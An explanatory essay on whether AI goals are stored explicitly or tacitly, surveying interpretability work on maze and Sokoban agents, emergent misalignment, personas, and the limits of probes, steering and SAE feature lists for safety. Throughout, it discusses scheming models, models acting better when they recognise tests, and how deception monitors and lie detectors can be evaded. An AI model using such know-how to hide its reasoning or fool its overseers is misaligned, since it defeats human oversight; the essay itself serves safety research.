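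People also tend to assume that a schemer would do its training tasks about as well as an AI with no ulterior motive. Carlsmith compares two factory farm workers. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If an AI's values and skills are mixed together like this, training would have some tendency to favour AIs like Fred, because it rewards performance.

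Scheming may also require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary good behaviour does. A helpful assistant could get much of its reward from well-tuned habits, but a schemer has to help because it calculates that helping will serve its goals later, and be ready to stop when it no longer will.

Other arguments about risk don't require an AI's goal to be explicit. A system with a tacit goal can still competently do the wrong thing in a new situation. Many people also worry that AIs will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. This would require a system that finds new ways to reach its goal when the old ones fail, which humans do despite being messy. The chess program probably wouldn't do this to get its queen out, since nothing suggests that it would sacrifice a piece for that. The argument about power therefore depends more on how flexibly a system pursues a goal than on whether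 the goal is explicit.

### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Researchers have looked for goals inside networks small enough to study in detail. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

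The team studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from that square, they predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the length of the route. This looks more like two tendencies that vary with the surroundings than a single goal stored separately.

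A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activities laid out like the maze. The team looked at these channels and found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activities in those 11 with activities from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

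An even simpler edit raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activities, at a chosen point in one of these channels. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route to a chosen square was 0.647 for this edit and 0.695 when the team edited all 11 channels. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-move route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

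Mini and colleagues describe these channels as redundant, distributed goal representations that can be redirected. But the channels may instead represent where the cheese is, in which case editing them makes the network misrepresent the cheese's location without changing its goal. Similarly, moving the sign for a canteen can send a hungry visitor to the wrong room without changing what the visitor wants.

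Another of the team's experiments fits this interpretation. They recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from the normal activations. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, and the team found that the effect was often the same as if the network couldn't see the cheese. Adding the difference didn't change how often the mouse went for the cheese, although one might expect it to if the difference measured how much the network wanted cheese.

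The team made a similar vector for the top right corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both edits had their usual effects, so the two tendencies are at least partly separable. None of these experiments found a state that represents cheese as the thing to look for. That goal may be tacit in the weights that turn activity at one point of a channel into movement towards that point.

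### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one bad push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes trained on the agent's internal state did far better than probes trained on the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before starting, the predictions from its internal state improved, which is consistent with the agent using the time to improve its plan.

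To test whether the agent uses these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the right first move at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. These are the success rates for 200 levels of each type, with the range across the agent's three layers:

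| Route edited | Directions from trained probes | Random directions of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how another Sokoban network builds its plans. Some of its channels each stand for one direction, and high activity at a square means a box there will go in that direction. The weights between these channels extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets a different route develop.

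These agents have explicit plans, which are separable from the aim of solving the puzzle because Bush and colleagues could change the route while the agent still finished the level. Whether the aim itself is explicit is less clear. The target squares are in the agent's input, and the aim of getting boxes onto them may exist only in how the weights build paths between boxes and targets. If so, the agent searches for plans without storing an objective, so it doesn't fit the 2019 definition of an optimizer.

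### One direction for many kinds of misbehaviour

In language models, the best-studied candidates for something like a goal are much broader than cheese or boxes. In 2025, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it express a desire to harm people or take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared a misaligned model's average activations with those of the same model before its narrow training. The difference gave a direction that was nearly the same across models trained on different narrow datasets. Removing this direction from the activations in every layer reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it in a single layer reduced the rate to 4%.

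However, when the earlier team removed the direction from the changes that training had made to the weights, the rate fell only to 13%. Similarly, in the 2026 paper, removing a small group of directions from the activations abolished the misalignment, but removing them from the signal that guides training did not prevent it. The misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on these directions while the model is running, but training also seems able to produce it by other routes. The earlier team also warned that success with a single direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

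Even if one direction controlled all the misbehaviour, it wouldn't specify a goal. A model that expresses a wish to harm people, insults its users and gives dangerous advice isn't obviously trying to bring about any particular outcome; it behaves more like a certain kind of person.

### A character instead of a goal

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, proposes that an AI assistant is best understood as a character. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires modeling the people and fictional characters who write or appear in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's traits, including its goals, explain most of what the AI does.

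One can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who puts security flaws in a program without being asked may well be malicious, so training on such programs makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the prompts ask for insecure code, writing it isn't evidence of malice, and training on nearly the same examples doesn't cause broad misalignment. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. These side effects are natural if training changes a character whose traits tend to go together, but there would be no reason to expect them if training only changed what was in a goal slot.

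Marks and his co-authors also cite evidence from inside models. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that could increase or suppress emergent misalignment. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. These directions affected behaviour, and either prompts or training could strengthen them. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It was present before the models were trained as assistants, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

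This is good evidence that models represent character traits and use those representations, but weaker evidence that a character is a single, definite unit. The direction for "evil", for example, breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Asking what sort of character would do something is also a flexible method, which may make it easier to explain surprising results than to predict them.

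Marks and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The representations a model keeps from its early training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favourable. Some features appear only after training as an assistant, although in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Much more training of this kind might also produce goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character. This is possible in principle, since networks have learned to play chess at a superhuman level without human text or games to imitate.

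They also describe an experiment with no clear interpretation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model usually prefers and one it usually avoids. In one version, the model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1%. Before its training as an assistant, the model typically treated the two results as equally likely. Perhaps the network has preferences of its own, or perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes, even in someone else's voice.

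A system could also have an aim that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, although no character wants to keep users engaged. The aim would then be tacit in how the model switches, and a list of every character's goals would not include it.

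## Which safety methods can rely on the simplification

Representations in neural networks seem to be only partly discrete, and whether a safety researcher can treat them as fully discrete depends on what she wants to do. A list of a model's goals would miss any goal that exists only in how the model switches between characters, but a researcher watching for one known kind of misbehaviour may not need a complete list.

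### Idealizations and real patterns

Scientists often rely on descriptions that are strictly false. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, but at room temperature and atmospheric pressure it predicts the volume of nitrogen to within a tenth of a per cent. One can defend discrete representations on the same grounds. If the claim "this direction carries the model's decision to refuse" gives the right predictions, it may not matter that refusal also depends on many other things.

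Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known argument of this kind. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) explains it by comparing three ways to predict a housekeeping robot. From the physical stance, one calculates how its motors and gears will move. From the design stance, one ignores the mechanics and assumes the robot works as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

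The beliefs to attribute to a system are roughly the truths that are relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. Suppose some people in a pub are discussing AI while a television shows a football match. Those who care only about AI will probably form beliefs about the conversation and not about the score.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. He still calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", because how well the strategy works isn't a matter of opinion. An observer who could calculate the movement of every atom wouldn't need the strategy, but the pattern in the behaviour would still be there.

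In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains what makes a pattern more than something an observer imagines. His illustration is a picture of black bars made of dots, printed several times with different amounts of random noise. Suppose the picture has 900 dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send a short description of the bars and then correct the dots that don't fit. If a share p of the dots are wrong, the corrections take at least this many bits on average:

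900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

In a 900-dot picture of bars, specifying which dots are wrong takes about 73 bits if 1% of them are wrong and about 730 if 25% are. If half are wrong, it takes 900 bits, so mentioning the bars saves nothing over describing the picture dot by dot. By Dennett's standard, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot one. He also accepts that one person may choose a simple pattern with many exceptions and another may choose a complicated pattern with few exceptions, without either being mistaken. Beliefs and features could be real in this sense even if no part of a brain or a network corresponded neatly to any of them.

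### When the error is unknown

At a thousand times atmospheric pressure, nitrogen takes up about twice the volume that the ideal gas law predicts. Chemists have measured this deviation, so they know when to stop using the law. Nobody has comparable measurements for the features of a language model. A description could be right about 99% of a model's behaviour and still be wrong about the dangerous behaviour, because the situations that bring it out may be rare or absent in researchers' test data.

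Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. If the activations in a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may conclude that a probe can decode refusal there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, she may conclude that the change works on the prompts she tested. Neither result is enough to conclude that the change will also work on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.

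The simplification is therefore safer for some purposes than for others. Five common ones need increasingly strong assumptions, roughly in this order:

| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Raising an alarm when a known signal appears | Some readable signal accompanies the danger |
| Steering behaviour | Changing the signal changes the behaviour without doing much other harm |
| Predicting a system from the beliefs and goals attributed to it | The pattern in its behaviour continues in new situations |
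| Inferring safety from finding nothing | The search would probably have found the danger if it were there |
| Certifying a model from a complete list of its features | Everything dangerous is a separate item, the list includes every such item, and someone has understood each one correctly |

### Alarms

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two kinds of detector for harmful requests. They trained probes on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as it read about 4,000 prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

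A plain linear probe distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. The chance that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 for familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 for new kinds. A probe limited to one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on other prompts of the same kinds, but it was distinctly worse than the plain probe on new kinds.

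The team had expected the opposite, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data. Part of the explanation is that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones, the kind an alarm is meant to handle.

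The SAE was useful in preparing the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks, and from this the team noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this difference and others like it, which presumably helped the plain probe as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about equally well.

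A probe used as an alarm therefore relies very little on the simplification. It will work as long as harmful and harmless prompts fall on different sides of a boundary, even if harmful intent is a mixture of many things in the model or a vague category that makes sense only to people.

Even a very accurate alarm can be a nuisance when the danger is rare. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that an alarm catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million prompts, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The alarm could still be worthwhile if each warning leads only to a second, more resource-intensive check.

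The signal a detector relies on also has to stay the same. Detectors that worked on models prompted to lie did little better than chance on some models trained to lie. Barez and colleagues warn that models might learn to hide the signals a monitor detects.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding or subtracting one direction, so it requires a signal that is separable from others as well as readable. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing the activations 10 units along one also changes the reading for the other by 3.

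Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic used steering in 2025 to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. When the auditors subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Their best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from SAEs did no better.

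The 8% is harder to interpret than the 0%. Subtracting the direction may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or disturbed the model in some other way that made it behave worse. Google DeepMind calls telling these apart a core difficulty. One check is to subtract random directions of the same length, which matters because random directions sometimes redirected the Sokoban agent too. Even if the 8% is uncertain, the audit gave Anthropic a good reason not to trust the 0%.

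The measured side effects of changing a model's internals vary widely. Removing Claude's internal character count affected little besides line breaks, but editing one fact about a subject with ROME often damaged other facts about it.

Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that uses SAE features and is meant to erase a concept, such as biological toxins, from a model's weights. It finds the SAE features related to the concept, then the columns of an MLP's output matrix that activate those features. It passes each column through the SAE, reverses the relevant features and puts the altered column back. This reduced accuracy on the chosen concepts nearly to chance while leaving general abilities largely intact, and it was more specific than the methods it was compared with. The result supports treating features as separate items, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because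 some prompts may still bring it out.

Steering is also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues report that a direction obtained from one set of examples often works worse on related tasks, perhaps because it captures superficial patterns in the examples. If the direction stops working, nothing signals the failure, and the model keeps running without the intended control. Steering is therefore better suited to experiments, in which someone checks the result, than to safeguards that run unattended.

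### Predicting from beliefs and goals

The intentional stance doesn't require a separate item inside the system for each belief or goal, so it avoids the problem, but only while the system keeps behaving as it has before.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises this objection in a comment under jbkjr's essay. People who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk usually predict that an AI will do something it has never done, on the grounds that it is pursuing the wrong goal. If having a goal only means that people can predict the system's behaviour well by taking the intentional stance, then past behaviour can show that the AI had a goal in the situations people observed. But it gives no reason why the same description should hold in a situation where following the goal would kill everyone. Shah thinks an argument for risk needs something more, such as details of the mechanism or an account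 of what training tends to produce.

jbkjr replies that one can require the description to predict new situations too, but agrees that one then needs further assumptions about how the system works.

The mouse in the maze shows how easily attributing a goal can go wrong. Someone who watched it only in training would have had excellent evidence that it wanted the cheese, and would not have expected it to head for an empty corner later.

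A better test is to use the attribution to predict what would change the behaviour. For example, a notice about the cancelled bus would change Alice's. Google DeepMind recommends testing explanations of AI behaviour by predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. An explanation that passes such tests in many different settings is more trustworthy than one that only fits past behaviour. But the settings still have to resemble the one that matters, and nobody can be sure that they do for a much more powerful future system.

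### Finding nothing

Suppose a team searches a model for signs of deception and finds none. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely the search was to find deception if the model was deceptive.

Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers only 30% of a model's computations. Say the team initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model contains a mechanism for deceiving people, and that the analysis would find it 30% of the time. If the analysis finds nothing, the probability becomes:

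(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.149

The search has barely changed the probability. If it had a 90% chance of finding the mechanism, the probability would be about 2.4%, which is a useful result. The calculation is easy, but nobody has a reliable way to work out the detection rate for a real model.

Researchers can estimate how often a method finds hidden goals by planting some on purpose. Barez and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked other teams, who didn't know the goal, to discover it. A goal that arises by accident over a long training run may leave different traces, so the method may find such goals less often than planted ones.

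SAEs add another source of error, since researchers examine the SAE's approximation instead of the model itself. A danger could be in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or a feature with a harmless label may contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report exactly what they searched. Researchers can usually justify saying that they found no deception circuit among the components with the highest scores, but not that the model has none.

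### Certifying a model from a list

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) suggests a way to rule out dangers nobody had thought to look for. If researchers could list every feature of a model, they could check each one and make claims about the model's behaviour in all situations, including untested ones. This requires the simplification to hold in its strongest form.

Suppose harm could come from any of 20 features, and a method finds each of them independently with probability 0.9. The probability that it finds all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The probability that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.1²⁰, which is almost exactly 1. These are the results for some other detection rates:

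| Chance of finding each feature | All 20 found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Almost 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | Almost 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | Almost 1 |

A method with a detection rate of 0.9 is therefore excellent for discovering problems but poor for certifying that there are none. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, it would need a detection rate of about 0.997 for each.

The features may not be independent. If the method either finds all 20 or misses all 20, the probability of finding every feature and the probability of finding at least one are both 0.9. The list is then much more likely to be complete, but one time in ten it will contain no warning.

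The lowest rate in the table is plausible. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. In the conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. SAEs may do better on real models, where nobody knows the true features or whether there are any. But the result shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good list of features. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds can also produce quite different lists, so the choice of list would be partly arbitrary.

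Even a complete list of features would leave out their combinations. Features that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, just as ordinary ingredients can make a poison. The largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, which form nearly 600 trillion pairs, too many for anyone to check.

Tacit dispositions would be missing from the list. An inspector who understood every item in Dennett's chess program could still miss its habit of getting its queen out early. Similarly, an AI might tend to gain influence over its users because of how hundreds of routines interact, even though none of them represents influence. Even a detection rate of 1 would not help, because the list would have no entry to find. A certificate would have to cover how the parts work together in every situation that matters, as well as what each part represents.

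### Partial and complete understanding

Google DeepMind's team has largely given up on complete understanding as a goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on today's models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarised Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

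One reason was the team's own experience with SAEs, which it spent much of 2024 making more accurate for a given number of active features. Google DeepMind says in retrospect that it was unclear what a lower error meant unless the error reached zero, and there was no sign that it would. The team learned more from trying to put SAEs to use. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and turning to complicated ones only when those fail. It still values SAEs for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

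Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability. Under it, a direction that reliably reveals or changes a behaviour is useful even if it isn't one of the network's true parts. The weakness is that researchers measure success on a substitute task, and that success may not carry over to the real problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test but miss every lie from a model that avoids writing such statements. Joshi and colleagues add that researchers need to state when success on the substitute should carry over, and that this requires some theory of what the method measures.

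Ambitious interpretability aims to explain completely how a network computes what it does. The argument for it, which Barez and colleagues attribute mainly to the researcher Leo Gao, starts from the same weakness. Partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure, and a model capable of deceiving people may put its deception wherever they aren't looking. Gao accepts that present methods are far from complete, and proposes judging them by loose standards at first and stricter ones as they improve. One such standard is whether a proposed mechanism is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour when researchers intervene on the network.

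Some researchers try to make the simplification true instead of assuming it. They train networks under constraints, such as forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that the parts have fewer connections and are easier to separate. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the largest models.

Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for teams that need protection now, and the ambitious approach for anyone who wants to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent in the long term. This matches the difference between the first two uses and the last two. But the guarantee isn't yet possible, since the most thorough analyses so far are of small networks in controlled settings.

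Some safety guarantees may not require examining a model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of the training data. The models resisted later training on this material, even after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtering works for knowledge that people can recognise in documents, though a model with internet access could still look it up. It is less clear what to filter out to prevent a model from acquiring an unwanted goal.

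It is also unclear what complete understanding would consist of. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations, where doing one and then another always amounts to a third. One team reverse-engineered how the networks did this, and a second found that account incomplete and proposed a different one. A third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and that a broader one covered them. If networks this simple took three attempts to explain, a certificate for a large one would also have to allow for revision. Several good accounts might also divide the same network into different parts. That would matter less for safety than for philosophy, as long as they all predicted the same behavior in untested situations.
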